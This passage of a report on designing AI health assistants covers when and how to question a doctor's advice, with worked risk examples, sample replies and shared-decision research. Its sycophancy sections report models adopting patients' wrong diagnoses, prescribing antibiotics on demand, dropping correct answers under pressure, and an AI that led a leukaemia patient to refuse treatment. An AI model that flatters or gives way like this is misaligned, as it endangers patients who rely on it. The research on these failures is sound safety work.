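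Calculating with odds gives the same result. Before the assistant objects, the odds that a recommendation is wrong are 5 to 95. An objection is eight times as likely when the recommendation is wrong (80% versus 10%), so after an objection the odds are 40 to 95. Halving the rate of mistaken objections to 5% makes an objection 16 times as likely when the recommendation is wrong, and the odds after an objection become 80 to 95.

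How sure an assistant must be depends on what it is asking the user to do. If it has a 30% chance of being right, it shouldn't tell a user that her doctor has made a mistake. But 30% may be more than enough to justify a five-minute call to a pharmacist if the possible harm is serious. The assistant would need to be much surer before suggesting that she stop a treatment.

The 5% is also an average over very different kinds of advice. Prescribing trimethoprim to someone who takes methotrexate is nearly always a mistake, so the assistant can be confident that the doctor is wrong once it has confirmed both drugs. It should have little confidence that a doctor was wrong to refuse antibiotics after examining a patient's throat, however fluent its argument, because few such refusals are mistakes. These error rates can't be estimated from how often doctors disagree, because two doctors often differ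 without either being wrong.

Asking first takes little effort by comparison. In the example, the assistant would question the 135 users whose doctors it was about to contradict and avoid about 48 mistaken objections, roughly one for every three users questioned. It could also drop some correct objections because of the users' answers. If it dropped four of its 40 correct objections, the remaining objections would still be right 43% of the time, but four more users would follow bad advice. A developer should therefore count the correct objections lost through questioning as well as the mistaken ones prevented.

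A recommendation is also less likely to be wrong when the assistant doesn't object to it. In the first row of the table, the assistant raises no objection to 865 recommendations, and 10 of those are wrong. The chance of an error falls from 5% to about 1%, which is reassuring but doesn't rule one out.

### AI and doctors compared

The 80% and 10% are invented, and a real assistant's figures depend partly on whether it is judging a diagnosis or a treatment. Recent models do very well at diagnosis. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared physicians with o1, a model OpenAI released in 2024. In one experiment with real patients from a Boston emergency department, o1 gave the correct diagnosis or a very close one early in the visit in 67% of cases, compared with about 50–55% for physicians, according to *Study shows LLMs can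 diagnose ER patients more accurately than physicians* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026).

The evidence on treatment is less consistent. Parsons, a doctor who studies how doctors choose treatments, argues that doctors are still better than AI at weighing the options because they know the patient and can revisit the decision as circumstances change. This is plausible, but Parsons supports it with examples and cites no direct comparison of treatment choices. By contrast, Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that o1 also excelled at decisions about managing patients' care in Brodeur's study.

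The Oxford trial by Bean and colleagues doesn't settle the question. *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, from the American Academy of Family Physicians, reports that the trial's chatbots managed only 56% of conditions correctly. That figure measures choosing where to seek care, not choosing between treatments.

*Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) compared models with physicians on whether patients needed self-care, a visit or further resources. Most models escalated care unnecessarily more often than the physicians did, although GPT-4o, now an old model, was slightly more accurate than the physicians on average. In *Towards Precision Therapy in Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (2026), a specialised model's first choice of treatment was right in 79.2% of 60 selected liver cancer cases, compared with 63.3% for residents and 66.7% for attending physicians. But an assistant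 for the public rarely has the scans and blood results needed to make such choices.

Treatment choices are also harder to score because doctors' choices vary so much. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), clinicians chose treatments for difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Without AI advice, they picked an option that five experts considered optimal in only 47.1% of 225 decisions. Together, they chose an average of 7.7 different treatments per case, out of 14 to 16. An assistant that disagreed with one of these clinicians would often agree with another, though the low score leaves room for useful advice.

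Strong diagnostic results may not carry over to a conversation. *ROUNDS* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models 1,035 cases, revealing each case a piece at a time. The models averaged 76.9% when they could choose from a list of diagnoses and 57.0% when they had to name one. The lower figure is more relevant here because users don't supply a list that includes the right answer, though the best assistants should do better, since most of the seven models were small or specialised.

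### Sycophancy and one-sided accounts

*The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) recounts the case of Joe Riley, an elderly man with leukaemia. In 2025 an AI convinced him that he had a rare complication and that the treatment his oncologist recommended would make it worse. His son consulted two doctors who had written a study the AI cited, and both contradicted the AI. Riley still refused treatment, and by the time he relented it was too late to save him.

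To measure this kind of sycophancy, the researchers had nine models diagnose 1,391 cases. A simulated patient then insisted on a different diagnosis over three more messages, without adding any new symptoms. The models adopted the patient's wrong diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations. The rate rose to 43.0% when the patient claimed to have a rare disease and a long history of being dismissed by doctors. People with rare diseases often wait years for a diagnosis, so such a history is a reason to look again, but it isn't evidence for the particular disease the patient has in mind.

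Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, the newest models in the test, adopted the patient's belief less often. When that belief was close to the right diagnosis, they adopted it in 10.7% and 15.7% of conversations, respectively. But GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of those conversations, usually to a diagnosis that neither it nor the patient had initially proposed. Across the nine models, mild disagreement that named no disease changed the leading diagnosis 65.0% of the time. Manoranjan and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning modes, which may have affected the results.

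A user's account of her doctor is one-sided even when it is honest, because the doctor isn't there to correct it. A small experiment outside medicine suggests that this could bias an assistant's answer. In *What Did They Mean?* (2026), chatbots interpreted ambiguous conflicts between teachers and students. They sided with the narrator in four of nine cases told in the first person and in none of nine told in the third. Nine cases are far too few to give a reliable rate, but developers can easily test for this bias by retelling a user's story in the third person. In 63 of the study's 72 responses, the chatbots used words such as "maybe" but still built the answer around one favoured interpretation, so a cautious tone doesn't show that an assistant has considered the doctor's side.

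The wording of the question matters less when the assistant has good evidence. Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, gave eight models the same trial summaries with opposite questions, such as "My doctor says X will work" and "My doctor says X won't work". The conclusions matched 72.0% of the time, compared with 76.2% when the researchers asked the same question twice. The gap grew to almost eight points in longer conversations. Ordinary inconsistency was the bigger problem, since nearly a quarter of the repeated questions produced conclusions that didn't match. An assistant could run its assessment several times and drop any objection that doesn't recur.

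Models are more likely to accept a false claim when the user raises it after the model has answered. Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, ran 1.2 million trials on five models whose weights are public. The models endorsed a false claim 2.5% of the time when it came with the question and 7.0% of the time when it followed a correct answer. These rates are much lower than those for diagnosis, probably because the questions had settled answers on US government health websites.

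*The Doctor Will Agree With You Now* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that pressure made most of the ten models tested more likely to abandon correct answers than wrong ones, which makes giving in more worrying than if it mainly corrected mistakes. After four increasingly sceptical messages about research findings, GPT-5 had abandoned 88% of its correct answers but only 68% of its wrong ones. Some of this gap may come from the answer "maybe", which was often wrong but gave the sceptic little to argue against.

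Users press for treatments as well as diagnoses. In *SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 19 models played an emergency doctor while a patient with viral sinusitis demanded antibiotics over ten exchanges. The models agreed to prescribe in 37.9% of the conversations, although their instructions included the guideline against it. The student with the sore throat might push an assistant the same way. Two models never gave in to this patient or to others who wanted opioids or a brain scan, so developers can expect an assistant to do better than the average.

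The person pressing the assistant may be a caregiver rather than the patient. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) simulated people seeking advice about an elderly parent, a child or a pet. When the caregiver wanted worse care than the guidelines supported, models switched from appropriate to inappropriate advice 10.0 to 51.1 percentage points more often than in neutral conversations. Claude Sonnet 5, the least sycophantic model in the test by Manoranjan and colleagues, had switched in 70.2% of these cases by the fifth reply, compared with about 19% in neutral conversations. A model that doesn't change its diagnosis under pressure may still change its treatment advice, so developers need to test both. The models also often failed to ask what the patient wanted, which is essential when a daughter says her father should refuse an operation.

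Joy and Farhan (2026), in *MedPRESS*, tested 20 models in conversations with insistent patients. They found that telling the models not to be sycophantic made several of them more robust but didn't eliminate unsafe agreement.

Sycophancy can make an assistant's objection very weak evidence that the doctor is wrong. If the assistant goes along with its users' doubts and objects to 30% of sound recommendations instead of 10%, it makes 285 mistaken objections alongside its 40 right ones, so only 12% are right. A developer also can't count the user's doubt twice. Strong doubts may mean that 15% of the recommendations are wrong, but if the assistant objects just because the user is doubtful, the chance of an error is still 15%.

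### Deferring to a doctor who is wrong

An assistant can also give too much weight to the doctor's opinion. After the seven models in *ROUNDS* had given a diagnosis, Fang and colleagues presented a wrong one, attributed either to experienced clinicians or to neighbours with no medical training. Every model was less accurate when the wrong diagnosis came from clinicians than when it came from neighbours, by 4.6 to 38.2 percentage points. In a further test on GPT-5-mini, the researchers changed only the description of the source, and accuracy was still lower with clinicians (64.9%) than with neighbours (71.8%).

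The clinician's rank also affects how often a model gives way. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5 switched to a medical student's answer 3.5% of the time and a specialist's 14.4% of the time. When a physician backed a wrong answer with a plausible but invented argument, models abandoned about 30% of their correct decisions. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) found that models misled by a senior source also became more confident in their errors.

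Some deference is sensible, because doctors are usually right. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, a specialist's correct answer raised Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy by 8.8 percentage points. The assistant should give a lot of weight to a doctor's description of how a throat looked, but very little to the doctor's opinion on whether trimethoprim is safe with methotrexate, which it can look up. If deference cut the share of wrong recommendations the assistant objects to from 80% to 50%, the assistant would miss 25 of the 50 errors in the example instead of 10.

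A message such as "my doctor says it's stress, but I'm sure it's my heart" pushes the assistant toward both opinions at once. Forming its own view before considering either opinion would help but isn't enough, because the models that gave way to patients and clinicians had already reached their own diagnoses. A developer could have the assistant summarise the clinical facts without either opinion, assess them, and save the assessment. The assistant would then compare its assessment with the doctor's advice, and revise the assessment only for a new fact or a reason that fits the facts.

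The assistant should ask for the doctor's reasons even when the user remembers them imperfectly. GPT-4o corrected 58.0% of its wrong answers when a medical student gave the right answer with a valid explanation, but only 36.4% when a specialist gave it without one. The invented arguments show that the assistant must also check those reasons. It should keep its warning if the woman with the urinary infection says that the doctor who prescribed trimethoprim was very experienced, but withdraw it if she says that the hospital stopped her methotrexate a year ago.

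## Telling the user about the disagreement

If the checks leave a real disagreement, the assistant has to tell the user, and its wording affects what she does next. Ringing a pharmacist would help the woman with the urinary infection, but she might instead stop taking both drugs, or decide that the out-of-hours service is useless and never use it again. Almost nobody has tested how an assistant should word such a message, so designers have to work from experiments with imaginary patients, a study of doctors who criticise their colleagues, and doctors' own codes of ethics.

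### How people react when an AI contradicts a doctor

In the closest experiment, *When AI Disagrees* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a team led by Penn State researchers studied 135 US adults who took part in a stress management session with a simulated doctor. The university's press release, *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (Tutella, 2026), gives more details. The doctor, "Dr. Alex", was a chatbot instructed to play a human doctor. The researchers used a chatbot because they could not practically get a team of real doctors to give everyone the same consultation. Dr. Alex discussed the stresses of each participant's daily life, recommended cognitive behavioural therapy, and offered a second opinion from an AI assistant named CareBot, which either agreed or disagreed with the recommendation.

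When CareBot agreed, participants found the recommendation more credible but also thought the doctor was lazier. When it disagreed, they saw more medical uncertainty and so trusted the doctor less. These effects appeared only when participants perceived Dr. Alex as more human-like, and over half found the chatbot human-like.

Accounts of the experiment conflict on whether the doctor seemed lazier when the AI agreed or when it disagreed. Tutella links perceived laziness to disagreement, as does the headline of a later summary, Shannon (2026), *In online experiment, AI disagreement increased perceived laziness and uncertainty*. The researchers' abstract links it to agreement, as does the abstract of their earlier conference paper, *Does Consulting AI for a Second Opinion Undermine Patients’ Trust* (2025). The abstracts are probably more reliable. The conflict matters little for an AI health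 assistant, because the user, not the doctor, asks for its opinion. In all the accounts, disagreement made the medicine look less certain.

According to Tutella, that effect was especially strong among people who believe machines are more accurate and objective than humans. People who ask an AI to check their doctor's advice may well be more likely to hold that belief, so an assistant's objection could influence them more than CareBot's influenced the average participant.

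The experiment can't show how a real patient would react to an objection from her own assistant. Dr. Alex was a chatbot that participants had just met, so they had no history of good care to weigh against one disagreement. The doctor also offered the second opinion, which may have made the disagreement less damaging or made the doctor look unsure. The session dealt with everyday stress, where a wrong recommendation would do little harm. A patient with cancer might react far more strongly, or trust an oncologist she knows well and dismiss the AI.

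A larger experiment suggests that the direction of the disagreement matters. Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher (2025), in *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, asked 1,606 US adults to imagine having a scan for lung cancer. Some participants got the results from a radiologist alone, and others from a radiologist and an AI that agreed or disagreed. Confidence in the radiologist fell only when the AI recommended more testing than the radiologist did. In that group, the AI put the risk of cancer at 5–15% and recommended another scan immediately, while the radiologist put it at 1–2% and recommended a repeat in six months. 48% of this group chose to wait the six months, compared with 63% of those who got the same advice from a radiologist alone.

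An assistant may therefore damage trust more by suggesting that a doctor has done too little than by suggesting that a doctor has done too much. The student whose GP refused him antibiotics already thinks he got too little. In the lung scan experiment, the strongest reactions came from people who generally want doctors to do everything possible, and they made up about 40% of the sample.

Lower trust isn't always bad, however. Someone who learns that her risk of cancer may be as high as 15% has good reason to want another scan, and a patient whose doctor has given her dangerous advice ought to trust that advice less. The assistant should change the user's view of the advice as much as the evidence justifies while hardly changing her view of the doctor.

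### How doctors talk about their colleagues

Doctors often have to comment on another doctor's care, and some do it badly. In *Physicians Criticizing Physicians to Patients* (McDaniel, Morse and colleagues, 2013), actors played a middle-aged man with advanced lung cancer who had recently moved to town. They visited US oncologists and family doctors and secretly recorded the visits. The doctors had agreed to take part in a study but did not know which patient was the actor. The man's records showed that his earlier treatment had followed the guidelines, and he never brought up his previous doctor.

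The doctors commented on his earlier care in 14 of the 34 visits. Of their 42 comments, 28 were critical and 12 were supportive. Ten doctors (29%) made at least one critical comment, and six of the comments were personal attacks, such as "This guy's an idiot!" about a colleague who had given the man radiotherapy. No doctor respectfully disagreed with the earlier care and explained why.

Eight of the critical comments were about how the previous doctor had spoken to the patient. The actors played a man who was still unclear about his diagnosis and prognosis, and some doctors blamed their predecessor for this. But patients who receive terrible news often don't take in even a clear explanation. An assistant could easily make the same mistake, because a user who has forgotten the doctor's explanation sounds like one who never received it.

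McDaniel and colleagues suggest that some doctors criticise a colleague to relieve their own anxiety, which leaves the patient feeling caught between two professionals. According to the University of Rochester Medical Center's *Trash talking among doctors busts teamwork*, McDaniel also thinks that some doctors mean to reassure the patient that he is in good hands now. A chatbot does something similar when it tells a user "You were right to question this". This makes the user feel better, but it makes the absent doctor look worse without giving any evidence.

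The study is small and covers one illness. Because it used actors, it could not measure how criticism affects real patients. McLean (2013), in *Capsule Commentary on McDaniel et al.*, points out most of these limits and advises doctors to raise concerns about a patient's earlier care directly with the previous doctor. An assistant usually can't do that, so the doctor hears its concern in the patient's words.

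Codes of ethics allow doctors to speak up about a colleague's care, within limits. McDaniel and colleagues quote the American College of Physicians' 2012 manual, under which it is unethical to disparage a colleague's competence to a patient "without substantial evidence". Under the World Medical Association's *International Code of Medical Ethics* (2022), doctors should not intervene in a colleague's relationship with a patient unless either one asks them to or the patient needs protection from harm. The code still allows them to recommend a different course of action if they think it is in the patient's best interests.

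The General Medical Council's *Good medical practice* requires British doctors to treat colleagues with courtesy and respect, but also to act promptly if a patient's safety may be seriously compromised. A doctor who takes advice and still thinks a colleague may be unfit to practise must report it. Under the American Medical Association's *AMA Code of Medical Ethics Guidebook*, doctors should likewise report incompetent colleagues to the appropriate body, which can investigate in ways a patient can't.

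These codes apply to doctors, not software, but designers can borrow the distinction between advice and competence. An assistant can question a piece of advice whenever the user asks about it or could come to harm. It would need much stronger evidence to question the doctor's competence, and one patient's account of one appointment almost never provides that.

### What the message should contain

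In a good message, the assistant says what it would question, gives the evidence, and says how sure it is. It also mentions what the doctor may know that it doesn't, suggests a question for the user to ask, and explains what the user should do until she gets an answer.

The objection should concern one specific recommendation. If the assistant writes "I have some concerns about your treatment", the woman with the urinary infection may also start to doubt her methotrexate, which she needs for her arthritis. "I'd question taking trimethoprim while you're on methotrexate" limits the objection to the trimethoprim. The evidence should be something a pharmacist can check in a minute, such as the names of two drugs that interact or the date and value of a blood test, rather than a vague phrase like "research suggests".

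The assistant also has to make its uncertainty obvious. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people, using difficult questions chosen so that the AI's advice was wrong. Participants could always decline to answer, but those with access to the AI hardly ever did. They were right about a third as often as people without it, yet nearly twice as confident. Rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the problem but didn't remove it. The result suggests that a user who gets a fluent answer may not notice that the assistant has little evidence for it, although the participants were not patients deciding about their own treatment.

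Designers can't rely on the label "AI" to make users cautious. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated identical advice as less reliable and were less willing to follow it when they believed AI had helped write it. But in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), readers found even inaccurate AI answers about as trustworthy as doctors' answers. Xu, a researcher quoted in Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, wants a health AI to be able to tell users, "You should not rely heavily on this answer."

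An expression of uncertainty works best if it covers only the uncertain part of the answer. For example, the assistant may be certain that trimethoprim is dangerous with methotrexate but not know why the doctor prescribed it, and it should say both. If its objection is probably wrong, it can say that too: "There's probably a good reason for this, but it's worth a five-minute call, because the harm would be serious if there isn't."

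The assistant should suggest something specific that the doctor may know, for example that the hospital stopped the methotrexate last year. The user can confirm or rule that out, whereas "your doctor knows you best" gives her nothing to check. In the Penn State press release, Sundar, one of the researchers, suggests that doctors explain why an AI might disagree with them, for example because its data came mostly from white Western patients. An assistant can also volunteer its own weaknesses. If it has never seen the user's kidney results, it should tell her.

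The assistant should suggest a question that the doctor can answer without defending anything. "Why did you give me the wrong antibiotic?" invites an argument, whereas "I take methotrexate every week. Is trimethoprim safe with it?" gives the doctor the missing fact and is still reasonable to ask if the assistant is wrong.

Finally, the user needs to know what to do while she waits for an answer. For a treatment she is already taking, the default should be to continue, because stopping suddenly can be dangerous. People who abruptly stop epilepsy drugs may have seizures, and some who stop beta blockers have heart attacks. For a drug she hasn't started, waiting a few hours is often safer, but someone with suspected meningitis or sepsis can't wait for a discussion about antibiotics.

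### How direct to be

The assistant should speak more plainly when the possible harm is greater, and put the instruction earlier in the message when the harm could happen sooner.

| Situation | How to open | What to do meanwhile | Whom to ask, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| An out-of-hours doctor has prescribed trimethoprim to a woman on methotrexate | "Don't take the trimethoprim yet" | Hold off on the new drug | Pharmacist or prescriber, before the next dose |
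| A GP has blamed stress for tightness in the chest on stairs, without an examination | "Someone needs to check your heart today" | Avoid exertion, and call an ambulance if the tightness comes on at rest | Another clinician, today |
| A hospital started a stomach-acid tablet two years ago, and the user doesn't know why | "It's worth asking whether you still need this" | Keep taking it | GP or pharmacist, at the next review |
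| A surgeon recommends an operation for a slipped disc, and there are no warning signs | "Physiotherapy is also a reasonable option" | Put off the decision | Surgeon, before agreeing to a date |
| A GP has examined a sore throat and refused antibiotics | "I can't tell from here that your GP was wrong" | Treat the pain | GP, if the plan is unclear or the pain isn't easing |

An assistant can easily be too forceful in cases like the stomach-acid tablet. Many people stay on these tablets longer than they need to, so the assistant's objection has a fair chance of being right. But the tablet may be protecting the user's stomach from another drug, such as aspirin, and she might not know that. Waiting a few weeks for the review will probably do her no harm, while stopping the tablet could lead to a bleeding ulcer.

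For the slipped disc, where both options are reasonable, the assistant shouldn't present its message as a disagreement at all.

### The two cases written out

The woman on methotrexate asked only whether to take trimethoprim with food. A poor reply might read:

> "You can take trimethoprim with or without food. Drink plenty of water and finish the course, even if you feel better. As you also take methotrexate, you may wish to mention this to your healthcare provider at your next appointment, as some medicines can interact."

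The reply answers her question and even mentions the interaction, but it tells her to finish the course and to raise the matter at an appointment that may be weeks away. By then she could have taken every tablet. The assistant should write something like this instead:

> "Don't take the trimethoprim yet. Together with methotrexate it can stop your bone marrow making blood cells, which can be fatal even at the low weekly doses used for arthritis. I'm sure about this risk. Before your next dose of either drug, call a pharmacist or the service that prescribed the trimethoprim. If you can't reach them, call 111. You can say: 'I take methotrexate every week and I've just been given trimethoprim. Can I have a different antibiotic?' Read them both labels, and if you've already taken any trimethoprim, tell them how much. The doctor may not have known about your methotrexate, because hospital prescriptions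 don't always appear on the GP's list. You still need treatment for the infection, so please call today. If you have a fever, mouth ulcers or unusual bruising, you need to be seen urgently today."

The first sentence protects her even if she stops reading there. The reply doesn't claim the doctor was careless, and she can use the likely explanation to decide what to bring up on the phone. It mentions both drugs because she might otherwise hold off on the antibiotic but still take her weekly methotrexate after already having some trimethoprim. It also mentions that she needs another antibiotic, because a frightened patient might throw the tablets away and leave the infection untreated, and it could spread to her kidneys.

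The student with the sore throat has told the assistant that his GP refused him antibiotics and didn't take him seriously. He has no signs of an emergency. A poor reply might read:

> "I'm so sorry your GP dismissed you. Severe throat pain can be a sign of strep, which needs antibiotics to prevent serious complications. Your GP should have done a swab. You know your body best, so I'd recommend seeing another doctor and insisting on a proper test."

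Nothing in the student's account shows that the GP dismissed him. The assistant has taken his side, applied American practice to a British appointment, and sent him to a second doctor without giving him anything to ask the first. A better reply would be:

> "That sounds really painful, and it's frustrating to come away feeling that nobody took it seriously. I can't tell whether your GP was wrong, though. Your GP looked at your throat and felt your neck, which I can't do, and those checks help to show who is likely to benefit from antibiotics. On average, antibiotics shorten a sore throat by less than a day. The pain still needs treating, and paracetamol or ibuprofen usually helps. A pharmacist can check which is safe for you. Did your GP tell you what to do if it doesn't improve? If not, you could message the surgery: 'You saw me on Tuesday about my throat, and it still hurts a lot. Why did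 you decide against antibiotics, and when should I come back?' If you can't swallow your own saliva, can't open your mouth properly or are struggling to breathe, you need to go to A&E straight away."

In this reply, the assistant acknowledges his frustration without agreeing that the GP caused it. With his question, he asks for the GP's reasons and a plan, both of which he may have missed the first time. The GP might reply that his tonsils showed no sign of a bacterial infection, or ask him to come back because the pain has lasted longer than expected. Either answer would be more useful to him than the assistant's guess.

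### Candour and trust

Some people think an assistant should soften nearly every disagreement. A patient who loses trust in her doctor may stop taking her medicines or avoid appointments, possibly because of an objection that turns out to be wrong. In one extreme case, an AI persuaded Joe Riley, a man with leukaemia, to refuse his oncologist's treatment. In the Penn State press release, Chen suggests that doctors can raise an AI's disagreement indirectly, by mentioning that one of their tools has highlighted some points and offering to explore them together.

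The case for candour is that patients are entitled to know facts that affect their care. *Duty to Disclose Someone Else's Error?* (Gallagher, 2011) discusses a four-year-old boy whose brain scan one hospital reported as normal. His condition worsened, and specialists at a second hospital saw that the scan had shown swelling. They thought he might have lived if the first hospital had noticed it. His parents asked repeatedly how a normal scan could become so bad in less than 48 hours. But the second hospital had told its staff not to comment on the earlier care because it feared legal liability, and the parents never learned about the error.

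Gallagher argues that the two hospitals should have investigated together and, if they found a clear error, told the parents. He also warns doctors against speculating. The second hospital did not know whether any competent radiologist would have seen the swelling or whether it was obvious only in hindsight. He writes that even a hint that the parents might check the first hospital's final reading could have sounded to them like a definite statement that the care was substandard.

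This seriously weakens the case for softening, because a hint may damage trust as much as a plain statement while telling the patient less. Chen's indirect wording suits a doctor, who can go through the points with the patient straight away, but a user who gets the same hint from an assistant late at night has to guess what it means.

But blunt wording also has drawbacks. Suppose an assistant raises 1,000 concerns about tablets that people take long term, and 300 of them are right. The percentages below are invented, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

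| Wording | Users who ring the surgery | Users who stop the tablet on their own | Real problems that reach a doctor (of 300) | Users who stop a sound treatment (of 700) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt: "Your doctor got this wrong" | 70% | 20% | 210 | 140 |
| Hint: "You may wish to mention this" | 30% | 3% | 90 | 21 |
| Specific: states the concern, tells the user to keep taking the tablet and gives her a question | 65% | 5% | 195 | 35 |

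Compared with the hint, the blunt wording brings 120 more real problems to a doctor's attention, but 119 more people stop a treatment that was right for them. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the tablets do. With the specific wording, most of those extra problems still reach a doctor and far fewer people stop the right treatment, but only because the example assumes that users follow the instruction to keep taking the tablet. A developer would have to test that assumption with real users.

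The balance is different for trimethoprim and methotrexate. Nearly every objection to combining them is right, and waiting a few hours for another antibiotic rarely does much harm. The assistant should therefore be blunt about the drugs, though it still has no reason to speak harshly of the doctor.

In general, an assistant should be open about facts and slow to assign blame. *How to deal with colleagues errors*, in Today's Hospitalist, describes a hypothetical case from a 2013 article by Gallagher and others. A neurologist treats a stroke patient whose primary care doctor had missed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, on two heart tracings. An assistant linked to the patient's record might find those tracings before the stroke. It should tell her that both show atrial fibrillation, that this can cause strokes, and that her record shows no treatment for it. She should ring her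 surgery that day and ask whether she needs a blood thinner. Gallagher thinks the case for disclosing another clinician's error is strongest when the information could spare the patient serious harm in future, as it could here.

When a user asks outright whether her doctor made a mistake, the assistant shouldn't dodge the question. It could tell the woman on methotrexate: "It looks like one, because these drugs shouldn't normally be taken together. I don't know whether the doctor had your full list of medicines." If the harm has already happened, the assistant can explain what the record shows and help the user ask the hospital for an investigation. It shouldn't guess what the investigation will find, because a bereaved parent who hears that better care might have saved the child will live with that thought even if the investigation finds otherwise.

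### When to suggest another doctor

The user should take most disagreements back to the named doctor as a question. A second opinion from another clinician makes sense when the decision is hard to reverse, as with major surgery, when the diagnosis is rare or doubtful, or when the doctor has answered the question and the answer still doesn't fit the facts. The assistant should help the user find out how long she can safely wait, and encourage her to tell the first doctor she is seeking a second opinion, since that doctor can send the scans and explain the reasoning. She could ask, "Before I decide on the operation, I'd like another surgeon's opinion. Could you refer me, and how long is it safe to wait?"

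The student with the sore throat doesn't need a second opinion unless his condition changes. Another GP would probably give him the same advice. If the second GP did prescribe antibiotics, the student might wrongly conclude that the first had made a mistake.

Changing doctors is a bigger step, because the patient may lose years of shared knowledge. McDaniel and colleagues accept that it is sometimes necessary when care has been clearly inappropriate. The assistant should look for a pattern, such as a doctor who repeatedly fails to examine a serious symptom, ignores abnormal results or won't explain a risky treatment. One refused request or rushed appointment isn't a pattern. The assistant should ask what happened at each visit before it suggests leaving, because it hears only the user's side and models give in more easily to patients who describe a long history of dismissal.

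The woman with the tight chest, whose GP has repeatedly blamed stress without examining her, meets that standard. Once another clinician has assessed her, the assistant can suggest that she keep seeing someone other than her GP about the tightness. Another doctor at the same practice may be the best choice, because they already have her records. If she wants to leave the practice, she should first find another that will accept her, so that her prescriptions and test results don't get lost.

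If a doctor has threatened a patient or behaved sexually towards her, the assistant should not suggest that she go back and discuss it. It should help her get care elsewhere and tell her how to contact the regulator and, if she wishes, the police.

A patient also doesn't have to prove that her doctor made a mistake to change doctors; they may simply not get on. If she dreads her appointments so much that she has stopped mentioning her symptoms, her doctor can't learn what he needs to know to treat her. The assistant could first ask whether she feels able to tell him about the dread. If she doesn't, it can help her find a doctor she can talk to.

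## Preparing the patient for a shared decision

People also consult AI health assistants for reasons other than doubt about their doctor. A woman with a painful knee who has to choose between an operation and physiotherapy faces a preference-sensitive decision, like the man with the slipped disc. Clinicians are meant to use shared decision making in such cases, which means that they and the patient compare the options and choose together, based on the evidence and the patient's values. An assistant can do part of this work before the appointment, when the patient has more time to think than she will in the surgeon's office.

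### What makes a decision shared

In *Shared decision-making in the medical encounter*, Charles, Gafni and Whelan (1997) tried to clearly define a popular but vague term, with a focus on life-threatening illnesses that have several possible treatments and uncertain outcomes. By their definition, a shared decision involves at least the physician and the patient, who both share information, take steps to build a consensus about the preferred treatment, and agree on which treatment to carry out.

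By this standard, a patient who settles on an operation while talking to a chatbot hasn't made a shared decision, because no physician took part. The conversation may still help her share information with her surgeon, who can explain the operation but relies on her for relevant details about her home, such as having a bedroom upstairs.

Later work loosened the definition. Charles and colleagues themselves recognised in *Decision-making in the physician-patient encounter* (1999) that the approach to a decision can change during a visit. A patient may arrive wanting the doctor to choose, then find she has a strong view once she understands the options. *Shared Decision-Making. A Primer for Clinicians* (Elwyn, Gulbrandsen and colleagues, 2025) goes further, telling clinicians that consensus is welcome but need not be the goal. Patient and doctor may also put the decision off.

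*A three-talk model for shared decision making* (Elwyn, Durand and colleagues, 2017) presents the model that clinicians can most easily put into practice. It divides the conversation into three parts. In team talk, the clinician tells the patient that there is a choice, offers support and asks about her goals. In option talk, they compare the alternatives, including their harms and benefits. In decision talk, they arrive at a choice that reflects the patient's informed preferences, guided by the clinician's experience. The conversation can move back and forth between the three parts and often takes more than one visit.

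| Part of the conversation | What an assistant can do beforehand | What needs the clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Team talk | Tell the patient that there is a choice, and ask what she wants to be able to do | Invite her to take part, and promise to support her whatever she chooses |
| Option talk | Explain what each option involves, and give average results where good figures exist | Say which options are open to her, and how her scans and other illnesses change the odds |
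| Decision talk | Help her put her first preferences and doubts into words | Respond to them, recommend an option if she asks, and take responsibility for the treatment |

The assistant's part in team talk matters because patients can't prepare for a choice they don't know they have. The 2025 primer warns that without an explicit invitation, people may not realise that there is a decision to make or that they could have a role in it. It also notes that doctors and patients often leave out the option of doing nothing for now, which an assistant can easily add.

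Elwyn and colleagues revised their model after consulting 19 experts, 153 members of interested groups and 316 doctors. Only seven of the 153 identified themselves as patients, and the model is a teaching tool for clinicians. It therefore describes the doctor's role well, but designers have to work out the patient's role from other evidence.

### Trials of decision aids and question lists

Researchers have tested patient decision aids for decades. These are booklets, videos or websites that make the decision explicit, give evidence on the options and help patients work out what matters to them. The latest Cochrane review, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), covers 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants and 71 decisions. It compares decision aids with usual care, which could include general information.

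| Outcome | Effect of a decision aid | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 11.9 points higher out of 100 | 107 |
| Accurate idea of the risks | 1.94 times as likely | 25 |
| Decisional conflict from feeling uninformed | 10.0 points lower | 58 |
| Decisional conflict from unclear values | 7.9 points lower | 55 |
| Patient leaves the decision to the clinician | 28% less likely | 21 |
| Choice matches the patient's informed values | 1.75 times as likely | 21 |
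| Regret about the decision | No difference | 22 |
| Length of visit, aid used beforehand | No clear difference | 5 |
| Length of visit, aid used during the visit | 1.5 minutes longer | 8 |

Decisional conflict is a patient's uncertainty about which option to choose, and the two rows in the table cover two of its sources. The effect on risk perception is large. If 30 in 100 patients understood the risks accurately with usual care, about 58 would after using an aid. The reviewers had high certainty in most of these results but only moderate certainty that patients' choices matched their values more often, which is arguably what the aids are for.

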